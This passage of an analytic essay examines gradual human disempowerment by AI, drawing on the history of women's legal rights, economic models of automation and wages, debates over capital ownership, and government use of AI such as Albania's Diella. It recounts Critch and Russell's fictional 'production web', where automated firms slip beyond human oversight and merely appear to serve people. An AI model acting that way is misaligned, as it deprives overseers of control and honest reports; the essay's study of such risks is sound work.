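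When schooling brings little reward, men lose too much by sharing power, so they vote for patriarchy. Industrial technology made schooling more valuable, and once its value passes a certain threshold, men do better by sharing power. In a version of the model with public schools, this result holds if mothers care more about their children's welfare than fathers do, but less than three times as much.

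Doepke and Tertilt also used their model to study a rise in employers' demand for women workers. Parents educate their daughters more and their sons less, wives work longer hours, and couples have fewer children. But the average amount of schooling per child stays the same, so men have no new reason to share power. In this model, a group can become more valuable in the labour market without gaining any legal rights. A model with different assumptions might not produce this result, but the result agrees with the timing of the reforms.

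The timing also fits their own theory fairly well. American women had almost seven children on average in 1800 and about 3.5 in 1900, while primary school enrolment rose from under half of children to nearly all. In England, the share of children aged five to fourteen at school rose from under 10 per cent in 1850 to about 70 per cent by the end of the century. Politicians and witnesses also talked about children. A New York merchant told a House of Commons committee in 1868 that, since his state had changed its law, women sent their children "almost universally to school".

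The English custody law of 1839 fits less well. Parliament passed it when hardly any English children went to school and families were about as large as they would ever be. Fernández also objects, in *Women's Rights and Development* (2011; journal version 2014), that men who wanted better-educated children could simply have made schooling compulsory, as they did during the same period. Doepke and Tertilt reply that schools work better when parents also teach their children at home, so each reform made the other more useful.

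Fernández offers a simpler theory, which requires only that men care about their children. She writes a person's welfare as log(c) + β(S + D)/2, where c is the person's own consumption, S and D are the welfare of a son and a daughter, and β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight parents give to their children. Coverture raises c for a husband, because he controls what the couple owns. But it works like a tax on anything he leaves to his daughter, because her husband gets most of the benefit. As families become richer and have fewer children, each child inherits more, and the gap between sons and daughters grows. Eventually a father does better under a law that forces him to be generous to his wife, because it also forces his sons-in-law to be generous to his daughters.

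She tested the theory on American states from 1850 to 1920, measuring fertility by the number of older children per woman. States with lower fertility reformed earlier. A typical difference in fertility between states (one standard deviation) changed the probability of reform by about 12 percentage points, or about 6.5 points when she allowed for permanent differences between states. She had predicted that states that already treated a couple's property as joint would reform later, because daughters there had less to gain, and they did. Wealth made no reliable difference once she took fertility into account, which fits poorly with a theory in which growing wealth is half of the cause.

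Parents do seem to have taken coverture into account when deciding what to own. In an abstract posted in Marginal Revolution's *Women's liberation as a financial innovation* (2019), Moshe Hazan, David Weiss and Hosny Zoabi argue that coverture gave the parents of daughters a strong reason to own land and buildings instead of money or shares. When states abolished it, families changed what they owned, credit became easier to get, and workers moved out of farming. Women's rights therefore affected the economy as well as being affected by it, and Doepke, Tertilt and Voena accept in *The Economics and Politics of Women's Rights* (2011) that development and women's rights promote each other.

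The two theories bear differently on the claim that standing depends on usefulness. Doepke and Tertilt argue that men gave wives power partly because they needed what mothers did for children, so unpaid work counted even though paid work did not. Fernández argues that men acted out of affection for their daughters, which does not depend on what the daughters could produce. If she is right, people can gain rights because those in power care about them, whatever their work is worth.

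### The case for the campaigners

Both theories explain why men might agree to reform, but neither gives much of a role to women, who had been demanding these laws for decades. After her husband took their three sons from her in 1836, the English writer Caroline Norton campaigned for the custody law that Parliament passed in 1839. In 1856, Barbara Leigh Smith and her colleagues collected about 26,000 signatures on petitions for married women's property rights. Ernestine Rose and Elizabeth Cady Stanton lobbied for New York's property law of 1848, and Susan B. Anthony organised petitions before the state gave wives control of their earnings in 1860.

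Campaigners also had to argue the case for reform. A father might dislike what coverture would do to his daughter without connecting it with his own power over his wife. According to the historian Elizabeth Warbasse, whom Fernández quotes, New York's law became certain to pass only when conservatives were convinced that it would benefit "their own wives and daughters". Fernández rightly reads this as evidence of fathers' interests, but it also shows that someone had to persuade the conservatives.

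The campaigners' case is strongest for the vote. Doepke and Tertilt's model can explain why men let women vote for school boards, since mothers would spend more on schools than fathers would, but they state that it does not predict that men would support general voting rights for women. A 2001 study of American suffrage movements by the sociologist Holly McCammon and her colleagues suggests that organisation and social change worked together. Suffragists won significant voting rights in 29 states before the constitutional amendment of 1920, and they succeeded more readily where women had already moved into new public roles.

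But pressure alone was often not enough. The philosopher John Stuart Mill presented a large petition for women's suffrage to the House of Commons in 1866, and it took another 52 years, a militant campaign and a world war before any woman could vote for a member of Parliament. Laws also guaranteed little without men's support. In 1926 Turkey replaced religious family law with a civil code based on Switzerland's. Women's position improved markedly in the cities, but family life in the countryside changed little.

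The most plausible account combines economic change and campaigning. Smaller families and the growing value of schooling weakened men's resistance in many places at about the same time. Campaigners then decided much of what the laws contained and when they passed, and without them women might have waited much longer for the vote. This is a judgement, since nobody has found a comparable country where the economy changed and women did not organise.

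### How far the reversal has gone

Only 4 per cent of the world's women live in economies that come close to full legal equality, according to the World Bank's *Women's Economic Opportunity Laws Only Half Enforced Globally* (2026). The average country scores 67 out of 100 for its laws on women's economic opportunities, 53 for enforcing them, and 47 for the policies and services needed to put them into practice. The enforcement score is based on legal experts' opinions, so it is less exact than it looks. Protection from violence is especially poor. On average, countries have a third of the laws they need, and a World Bank director said that enforcement fails 80 per cent of the time.

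Over two years, however, 68 economies passed 113 laws that improved women's position. Madagascar and Somalia lifted bans on women working in sectors such as construction and manufacturing, and Egypt raised its score by nearly 10 points, more than any other country.

The medieval historian Judith Bennett doubted that changes of this kind amount to equality. In *History Matters* (2006), she described a "patriarchal equilibrium", in which women's lives change a great deal while their position relative to men stays much the same. She found that for most of the past seven centuries, women in England earned between half and three-quarters as much as men, although the work and the economy had changed almost completely.

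Her best example is brewing. In 1300, women brewed most of the ale in England, usually at home and for small profits. Beer made with hops kept longer and travelled further, so brewing became a large and profitable business, and by 1600 men dominated it in London. Women lost this work when it became more valuable, the opposite of what would happen if standing simply followed economic value. Male brewers could borrow money, sign contracts and join guilds more easily than married women could. Today women can start a business on the same legal terms as men almost everywhere, but only about half of the economies the World Bank covers promote equal access to loans.

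Bennett's equilibrium describes pay better than it describes law. Control of a wife's earnings passed from her husband to her, and women's suffrage ended men's monopoly on voting. These changes improved women's position relative to men and have lasted for more than a century in Britain and the United States. But Bennett was right that new legal rights or new kinds of jobs may leave the gap between the sexes largely unchanged.

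Lerner was more hopeful. She argued that because patriarchy had a beginning, people could end it, and she expected that they would. Her argument is sound if it means only that patriarchy is not a fixed feature of human life. Her expectation needs other support, since farming and writing also had beginnings and show no sign of ending. The end of coverture offers some, because it shows that a legal system that had subordinated wives for centuries could be dismantled, though this took American lawmakers about 140 years.

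## AI and paid work

When the plough took women out of the fields, men did the ploughing, and landowners and kings still depended on human labour. AI would instead move work from people to machines. The economic part of the gradual disempowerment scenario is about what would follow if this happened to most paid work.

### From staff to managers to markets

A firm that cuts its costs by giving a task to AI can charge less, so its competitors have to do the same or lose customers. Firms first replace the people who carry out tasks such as answering customers or writing routine code. Managers then become the bottleneck because AI systems finish work faster than a person can check it, so a firm that lets software approve the work gets ahead of its rivals.

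People could lose paid work to AI slowly or abruptly. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms that can employ people, machines or both. Where firms mix the two, each can gradually reduce its human share as AI improves, and total employment changes smoothly. Where some firms use only people and others only machines, a small improvement in AI can drive all the human-only firms out of business at once. An industry could therefore lose its human workforce suddenly without anyone seizing power.

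The money that used to pay wages then goes to whoever owns the AI, the chips and the power stations. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes AI as "artificial labour", which does the work of an employee but which a firm can own and accumulate like machinery. Firms have less reason to make what former wage earners want, because those people have less to spend. A builder who could put up either flats or a data centre builds the data centre, because it earns more.

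### The production web

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) tells a fictional story in which this process runs to completion. Competing companies sell "management assistant" software that reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends decisions. Managers discover that it can direct their staff without them. One company adds a version that can do software engineering, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job. Companies that insist on keeping human employees fall behind, but life improves in nearly every country because goods are cheaper and most people who lose their jobs get generous severance pay.

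The automated companies do business fastest with one another. Those in materials, construction, utilities, freight and precision manufacturing can together supply everything they need, so they form a closed loop called the production web. The web still sells cheap goods to people but does not depend on those sales. The companies' goals come from software that learned to imitate executives, and are a vague mix of profit, size, market share and status. Auditors cannot follow the paperwork, and board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people rely on the factories for basic needs and cannot stop them, while farmland, drinking water and even oxygen run short. In the best ending, people manage to shut the web down and then endure decades of hardship.

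The early steps are believable. Firms that can negotiate at machine speed will prefer partners that can do the same, and automated systems have already done damage that nobody intended. In the "flash crash" of 2010, interactions between many companies' trading algorithms took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, though Critch and Russell acknowledge that people later reversed the damage. A closed loop of automated companies is harder to believe. A steelworks that sells only to other automated companies still has shareholders, occupies land and needs permits, so owners and governments would have many chances to intervene. Critch and Russell reply, correctly, that people also built the oil and tobacco industries and then struggled to regulate them, but governments did not lose the physical ability to close a refinery.

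### How wages could rise and then collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, the economists Korinek and Suh (2024) model how automation would affect wages. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task a person can.) They divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. People can do every task, and machines can do more of them as technology improves, starting with those that need the least computing. Production needs all the tasks, so a shortage of any one limits output. Automation can therefore raise wages at first, because machines make the automated tasks plentiful while the work that only people can do becomes scarce by comparison.

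With the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, their formula for output simplifies to

Y = 0.5 / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L]

Here Y is output, Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is capital, including the machines, and L is labour, fixed at 1. The wage is the extra output from one more unit of labour. At the start, Φ is 0.608 and K is 4.6, which gives an output of 2.14 and a wage of 1.40, so workers receive about 66 per cent of income.

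Suppose machines become able to do 80 per cent of tasks while the capital stock stays the same. Output rises by 31 per cent, to 2.79, but the wage falls to 0.62 because workers crowd into the remaining fifth of tasks. If capital also doubles, the wage rises to 1.67, 19 per cent above its starting level, although labour's share of income still falls to 37 per cent. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation.

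If machines can eventually do every task, a worker is then worth exactly as much as a unit of machinery, and the wage drops to 0.5, 64 per cent below its starting level, however much capital there is. The drop comes before machines can do the last task. Once there are more workers than the remaining human tasks can absorb, some of them have to compete with machines, and this sets the wage for everyone.

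Korinek and Suh simulated four cases:

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, without end | Grow about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Grow slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail of hard ones | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

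If some harder tasks always remain for people, faster automation can raise wage growth up to a point. Korinek and Suh's parameter values put that point at machines taking over 9 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. Above that rate wage growth slows, and above 18 per cent wages collapse. When they added a fixed resource, such as minerals, that earned a tenth of income, wages peaked after about ten years even though the hard tasks never ran out. Reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, could keep wages growing even after machines were able to do everything.

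The model leaves out power. A single representative household supplies all the labour and owns all the capital, so when wages collapse the household gets richer. The results also depend on two unknowns identified in Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), the complexity of the tasks people do and the speed of AI progress. The model assumes that progress continues. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual disempowerment scenarios share this assumption, and a long interruption would give capital and governments time to catch up.

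### One labour share, two outcomes

A collapse in labour's share of income could lead to very different lives for workers. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income a year, 60 of which go to wages, and AI then reduces the labour share to 10 per cent.

| | Before | Output quadruples | Output grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Wages | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Income of owners | 40 | 360 | 900 |
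| Labour share | 60% | 10% | 10% |

Total wages fall by a third if output quadruples, stay the same if it grows sixfold, and rise by two-thirds if it grows tenfold. But wage earners have a tenth of the spending power in all three cases, so they have lost most of their influence over what the economy produces. This relative disempowerment remains even if their pay rises.

Absolute disempowerment depends on prices as well as pay. If food, housing and heating for all the workers cost 20 units, they can still afford them on total wages of 40. But they could not afford them on wages of 100 if AI companies' demand for land and energy pushed the cost above 100. The speed of growth matters too. Output takes about 70 years to quadruple at 2 per cent a year, but just over eight years at 18 per cent, the long-run rate in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario.

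Owning capital can turn the workers' loss into a gain. If they own a tenth of it, their income from wages and capital starts at 64 and rises to 76 when output quadruples, or to 190 when it grows tenfold. Their share of all income still falls from 64 per cent to 19 per cent in both cases.

### Work in late 2026

According to Census Bureau figures that *Fortune* reported in December 2026, a quarter of American businesses used AI, as did more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms. Gallup found that in the third quarter, 53 per cent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16 per cent used it daily. At the leading AI companies, AI writes most of the code and does a growing share of the research.

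American workers' share of income fell to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026) reports that this is the lowest figure since the series began in 1947, and that corporate profits rose 9 per cent in the same quarter. On a broader measure, pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026). Workers had received at least half in every full year since 1929, and 2026 looked likely to be the first exception.

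Most of the decline in workers' share of income happened before the current AI systems existed, although the decline is consistent with the scenario's prediction. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, puts the share for businesses outside farming at 66.2 per cent in late 1960 and mostly between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010. The share had fallen by at least nine points before anyone could use a chatbot at work, and has since fallen perhaps one or two points below its recent range. AI may have contributed to the latest fall, but the totals don't distinguish its effect from that of whatever caused the earlier one.

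Productivity growth was also ordinary. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports a 2.1 per cent rise over the year to the third quarter, close to Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual case and far below 18 per cent. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports faster growth in the third quarter alone, at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent, and a 0.7 per cent fall in unit labour costs, which are what firms pay workers for each unit of output. When these costs fall and prices do not, labour's share of income shrinks. However, one quarter is too short to establish a trend.

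The clearest warning concerns people starting their careers. In 2025 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied payroll records and found that employment of young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 16 per cent relative to less exposed workers, while experienced workers had not lost ground. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) misreports this as a 16 per cent rise in unemployment, which payroll records do not measure. The fall in employment could come from firms hiring fewer beginners, without dismissing anyone. If firms keep hiring fewer beginners, there will be fewer experienced people to check AI's work in ten years.

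### Using AI and giving it authority

None of these figures measures how much authority firms have given to AI. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, point out that a firm may use AI tools without delegating any economically meaningful decision to them. An accountant who asks a chatbot to draft a letter and a company whose software pays invoices without human approval would both count as users in a survey. To measure delegation, researchers would need to know which tasks firms have handed over, how complete the audit logs are and how often people override the system. Gondauri and Batiashvili say such data do not yet exist globally.

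Job titles are a poor measure of who controls decisions. A manager who approves hundreds of AI recommendations a day without reading them has only nominal authority. A better test is whether someone in the firm can still reverse a decision, and whether the firm could afford to let them. A programmer whose AI writes all the code may still have control by this test. A loan officer who writes every letter personally may have lost it if software decides who gets the loan.

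People can benefit from delegating decisions, as they already do with doctors and pilots. The AI researcher Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that if an AI system is reliably aligned with people's interests, letting it make decisions could increase their effective control, and refusing to do so could be a grave mistake. But competition rewards firms for delegating whether or not anyone has established that the system is reliable.

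### Shares and taxes

Davidson's main objection to the economic argument is that somebody receives the machines' income. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and AI can invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, people can quickly make more of them, and the competition may drive wages down to the cost of running the systems. Governments could also tax those wages. He also doesn't see why competition would favour AI that owns its own capital, since a person can let an AI make as much money as possible without supervision and still keep the proceeds.

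He does not expect the result to be fair. Since a small fraction of people own most capital, economic power would become highly concentrated. But he distinguishes a few people gaining power over everyone else from humanity as a whole losing it. He guesses that humanity losing control in a world that has solved technical alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

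Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied that both shares and taxes work only as long as a state enforces them. The remedy therefore relies on the state to protect people, though the state may also come to need them less. Davidson answered that property already depends completely on the state, so nothing would change. A defender of the scenario responded that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. The defender's argument is better, because even if people depended on the state's protection no more than they do now, they would have nothing to fall back on if it failed.

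Kulveit also doubted that income collected in people's name would remain under their control. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the name of the King, who has very little say in how the government spends it. The monarchy's loss of control was sometimes violent, with Charles I executed and James II deposed along the way.

Many people have no capital to live on. Trammell reports in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about 25 per cent of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42 per cent owned no stock in 2022. Poorer households that own anything mostly own part of a house, which is of little use to an automated economy. Even if everyone held the same mix of investments, income that came entirely from capital would be as unequal as wealth is now, which is more unequal than income has been in any country on record. Small investors are also shut out of many young private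 companies. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent today.

Trammell concludes that only a global and steeply progressive tax on capital or capital income could keep inequality from becoming extreme. Irwin, Wu and Barez propose a smaller measure, a tax on tokens, which are the units of text AI companies bill for. Governments would collect it where customers use the AI, so countries without data centres would also get revenue. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Trammell that such plans assume a working human government whose taxes people and machines pay. He suggested that if AI and robots are multiplying without limit, the distribution of wealth among humans may be the wrong thing to worry about.

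### The decline of the aristocracy

Owners of capital have lost their position before. *Gradual Disempowerment* mentions the landed aristocracy of England, and Beren Millidge, in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, develops the comparison for feudal landowners in general. These landowners entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the political system, and industry needed enormous investment, so they should have been able to buy the new economy. Instead, within one or two hundred years they were minor players at best, after revolutions in some countries and without violence in others.

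Millidge gives several reasons. Capital shifted from farmland, which paid steady rents, to factories and railways, which had higher but riskier returns. Landowners could not buy a share of everything, because most of the growth came from new firms that often started small and reinvested their profits. Landowners also could not tell how much a factory would earn on a particular site, so they charged rents that left much of the gain to the industrialist.

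Small losses of this kind compound. If existing owners lose 1 per cent of the value to newcomers in each round of growth, the original owners have about 37 per cent left after a hundred rounds. Millidge thinks incumbents actually keep less than half of the value in each round. Even if they kept exactly half, the original owners would have less than 1 per cent after seven rounds.

The arithmetic is right, but the newcomers in the Industrial Revolution were people, who could own the factories they built. Under current law, AI systems cannot own anything. For humanity to lose its share in the same way, AI agents would have to acquire property, and Millidge concedes that there is little direct economic incentive to build independent agents. They might instead arise through mistakes, malice or a slow increase in autonomy.

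Millidge also argues that owning shares usually gives investors little more than the power to stop the worst abuses, because managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do. This argument applies even if AI owns nothing, and it implies that a person could own shares in every AI company without having a say in their decisions. Anthropic, the AI company, filed to go public in October 2026 under a structure that gives public shareholders almost no control, according to *Fortune*.

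Readers of Millidge's essay raised two good objections. The first was that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average, though others answered that this counts only the survivors and leaves out the French royal family and China's Qing dynasty. The second, more serious objection was that if AI were fully aligned with its owners, the right comparison would be an aristocracy whose managers, engineers and workers all devoted themselves to making it richer, and that aristocracy would probably have kept its position. Kulveit expects the AI systems inside companies and ministries to serve the institution instead of the people nominally in charge of it, and much of the disagreement about ownership depends on whether he is right.

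Another reader questioned whether decline would be bad. Many individual aristocrats profited from industry, and as their class lost relative power, life improved for nearly everyone else. If sophisticated AI systems deserve moral consideration, sharing the future with them might be no worse than sharing it with the next generation. Millidge agrees that the aristocrats' descendants are probably no worse off than they would have been without industry, and expects that people could also live very well while their share of the economy shrank towards zero. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a similar outcome, in which people and AI both accumulate capital. The human part of the economy becomes a vanishing fraction of the whole, though inequality within it may be limited. This outcome depends on AI respecting human property rights.

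The argument is right that a smaller share of a much larger economy can be a good bargain, as in the tenfold case above. But a nobleman's grandson who had lost the estate could become a lawyer or an engineer, because society still needed both. People who lost their capital after AI had taken over paid work would not have that option.

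## AI in government

Shares, pensions and benefits support people only while a government enforces them, so much of the scenario depends on how governments would behave once AI did most of the work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve people partly because states need people as taxpayers, as soldiers and police, and as officials who make and apply the law. AI could reduce each of these needs, and several governments have already begun to use it for official work.

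### Taxpayers, soldiers and officials

Taxes on work are the largest source of government revenue, according to Irwin, Wu and Barez, so governments have a reason to keep people employed. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers conceded rights to their subjects largely because they had to bargain with them for the money and men that war required.

Irwin and colleagues quote a formula from Korinek and another economist, Lee Lockwood, for the most that a government could raise by taxing work:

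R = (1 − α) / [1 + ε(1 − α)]

Here R is the maximum revenue as a share of national income, α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 and workers receive 60 per cent of income, R is about 46 per cent. If they receive 10 per cent, R is under 10 per cent. The choice of replacement tax then matters a great deal, because a sales tax would still tie the budget to what people can afford to buy, whereas a tax on the profits of AI companies would not.

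Soldiers and police connect a government to its people because they can refuse orders and their families live among those people. In August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. One refusal is not always enough, as in 1989, when the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing and other commanders cleared the city.

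Bahrain is close to a test case for what happens without this tie. Its Sunni royal family keeps most of the Shia majority out of the security forces and recruits Sunnis from countries such as Pakistan and Jordan. In 2011 those forces, backed by Saudi troops, crushed a mass uprising. Automated surveillance and autonomous weapons could give any government a force with as little sympathy for protesters, without recruiting abroad. Kulveit and colleagues add that such a government might predict unrest and prevent it.

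Officials, judges and jurors also decide how a law works in practice. In eighteenth-century England, jurors often spared defendants by valuing stolen goods at just under the sum that carried the death penalty. But in 1955 an all-white jury in Mississippi acquitted the men who had murdered Emmett Till, a Black fourteen-year-old. Automated enforcement would reduce both kinds of discretion, which would not be bad in every case. Kulveit and colleagues worry more about the long run, in which AI might write laws so complex that people could not follow or challenge them without AI's help.

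### The evidence from oil states

A rentier state funds itself from sources such as oil income, so it depends little on taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues use such states to illustrate their argument about taxes, citing only a 1987 book edited by Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani. Political scientists have since tested the idea with much more data and disagree about the result.

Michael Ross made the best-known statistical case that oil wealth impedes democracy in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). He compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after he accounted for income and several other differences. He found some support for three explanations. Governments with oil money tax less and spend more on patronage, they can afford stronger security forces, and their economies draw fewer people into the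 industrial and service jobs that have encouraged demands for democracy elsewhere.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of oil. Haber and Menaldo followed each country over time, in some cases from 1800, to see whether it became less democratic as its resource income grew. They found that this was generally not the case, and some of their estimates linked higher resource income to more democracy.

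Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that the effect of oil wealth on democracy depended on the period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. After governments nationalised the industry and kept the profit themselves, oil wealth did make a transition to democracy less likely.

The most convincing reading of the evidence supports a narrower claim than the scenario needs. Oil revenue seems to help autocrats stay in power, but there is much less evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. Thad Dunning argued in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that oil can stabilise a democracy, because rich people have less reason to fear redistribution when the state has another source of money. Apart from China, most of the countries likely to automate first are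 established democracies.

The finding about nationalisation also matters for AI, because many governments may be unable to tax AI profits. Irwin and colleagues point out that a handful of countries host nearly all the leading AI companies, and that multinational companies can move their profits to places with low taxes. A government that lost its income taxes and could not tax AI profits would be poor and would depend more on its remaining taxpayers. The rentier comparison therefore fits the United States and China better than it fits most other countries.

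Oil states also still employ human police, clerks and judges, so they are evidence only of what happens when a government doesn't depend on its citizens for taxes. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens a high standard of living but very little power, which resembles relative disempowerment much more than absolute disempowerment.

### Four attempts to hand over official work

Governments have given AI official work in very different ways. The table compares four cases from 2025 and 2026.

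| Case | Who decided | Work for AI | Who can overrule it | Public announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albania, procurement | The prime minister | Overseeing public tenders, according to the announcement | The prime minister | Yes, with great publicity |
| United Arab Emirates, laws | The cabinet | Drafting laws and suggesting changes | The cabinet and the rulers | Yes |
| United States, transport rules | Leaders of the Department of Transportation | Writing first drafts of regulations | Department officials, White House reviewers, courts | No, journalists obtained internal records |
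| United States, Medicare | The agency that runs Medicare | Screening requests for certain treatments | Clinicians, then appeal bodies | Yes |

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, introduced an AI "minister" called Diella to oversee all public procurement (bne IntelliNews, *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*, 2025). Rama promised that tenders would become "100% incorruptible". Diella had started as an assistant on the government's website for public services. The state's IT agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta*, 2026).

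The president's decree on the new cabinet did not list Diella among the ministers. It made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual ministry, according to the Albanian Government's notice of the swearing-in. Three days after the decree, Rama showed parliament a video in which Diella's avatar said it was there to help people, not to replace them, according to Semini (2025), in *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*. Opposition members banged on their desks and walked out.

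A month later, DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) found no evidence that Diella had a real part in decisions. The government had not explained what data the system used or who supervised it. Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella* quotes Rama saying much the same about its role: "Diella does not make decisions — we decide for her!"

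Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the parts of the decrees that concerned Diella. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 but declared that the use of AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). The court published its reasons a month later. The majority held that Diella is a tool for processing procurement data and has no legal capacity of its own, while two judges would have struck the provisions down, according to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). Because Diella holds no office under this ruling, the rules on who may become a minister and what other posts a minister may hold do not apply to it.

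In late 2026 the government still described the use of AI in procurement mostly as a plan. Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026) reports that in November Rama presented a centralised purchasing system in which AI is to analyse risk. 24 Ore's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026) reports that a second assistant, Gjoni, will join Diella in the system. In the Media and Information Agency's undated notice *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister gives autumn of the following year as the target for bringing AI into procurement.

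Investigators are looking into alleged bid-rigging at the agency that built Diella, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Even if the allegation is false, software cannot make tenders incorruptible while people at an agency can change it. If Diella worked, it would shift power from procurement officers to programmers and the prime minister, which would concentrate power among people rather than transfer it to AI.

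In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a more ambitious system, which would connect federal and local laws with court rulings and public services, track the effects of each law, and suggest amendments. Dubai's ruler, Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, expected it to speed up lawmaking by up to 70 per cent. Nineteen months later the government was still developing the system, according to the cabinet's secretary-general, Maryam Al Hammadi, in Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026).

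The United Arab Emirates issued a federal decree-law on the use of AI by government bodies on 8 December 2026 (Emirates 24|7, *UAE issues federal decree-law regulating use of AI in government entities*, 2026). Al Amir (2026), in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*, describes it as an attempt to balance innovation with transparency, cybersecurity and individual rights. Voters would lose little influence if AI drafted the country's laws, because the partly elected Federal National Council can only advise on them. AI would take over work from civil servants and lawyers, who have no democratic mandate but can warn a minister that a draft is unjust or unworkable.

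In December 2025, staff at the US Department of Transportation learned at a demonstration that the department planned to have Google's Gemini write first drafts of regulations, as Jesse Coburn of ProPublica reported in *Government by AI?* (2026). The department hoped to have a complete draft ready for White House review within thirty days, instead of months or years. Its top lawyer told staff that rules did not have to be perfect, only "good enough". The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule that it had not yet published.

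American law gives outsiders several chances to object to a rule. An agency must normally publish a proposed rule, consider public comments and explain its decision, and a court can overturn a rule that the agency has not justified. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned the Department of Transportation's repeal of a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because the department had not adequately explained it. But judges mainly review the written reasons, and a language model can produce plausible reasons for almost any rule, including reasons that no official considered.

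Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, has gone further by using AI in individual decisions. In January 2026 it began a six-year trial in six states under which private companies use AI to help screen requests for certain treatments, such as some nerve stimulators and knee operations. If the screening points towards refusal, a licensed clinician must make the decision, and patients and doctors can appeal. However, these clinicians work for the companies, which receive a share of what Medicare saves by not paying for care the companies consider wasteful.

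The transfer to Diella has been the most publicised of these but has moved the least authority so far. It came with a cabinet announcement, a speech in parliament and a constitutional case, while the transport department was already using AI to draft an aviation rule. A researcher who counted only official announcements would misjudge which transfers matter most.

### Who really decides

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained how a person can have formal authority, the right to decide, without real authority, which is effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior who knows little about a case accepts a subordinate's proposal as long as their interests are reasonably close, because rejecting it blindly would usually be worse. Superiors who have more to supervise know less about each case, so they approve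 more proposals and have less real authority.

This argument can also apply when the subordinate is an AI, and officials can end up approving its recommendations without reading them, just as managers in firms can. A minister who receives a single finished bill has fewer practical choices than one who receives three options and a memo on their faults, though both have the same legal powers. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, politicians also ask AI what the existing law says, so they depend on it even to judge its proposals.

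Officials may also lose the ability to disagree. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that institutions under pressure treat human deliberation as a delay and bypass it, and that each bypass leaves their staff less able to take over again. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to contest decisions. The figures come from a theoretical model, and no government has supplied the data to test them. The mechanism is still plausible, because an agency that stops training people to draft rules will soon have few staff who can recognize bad ones.

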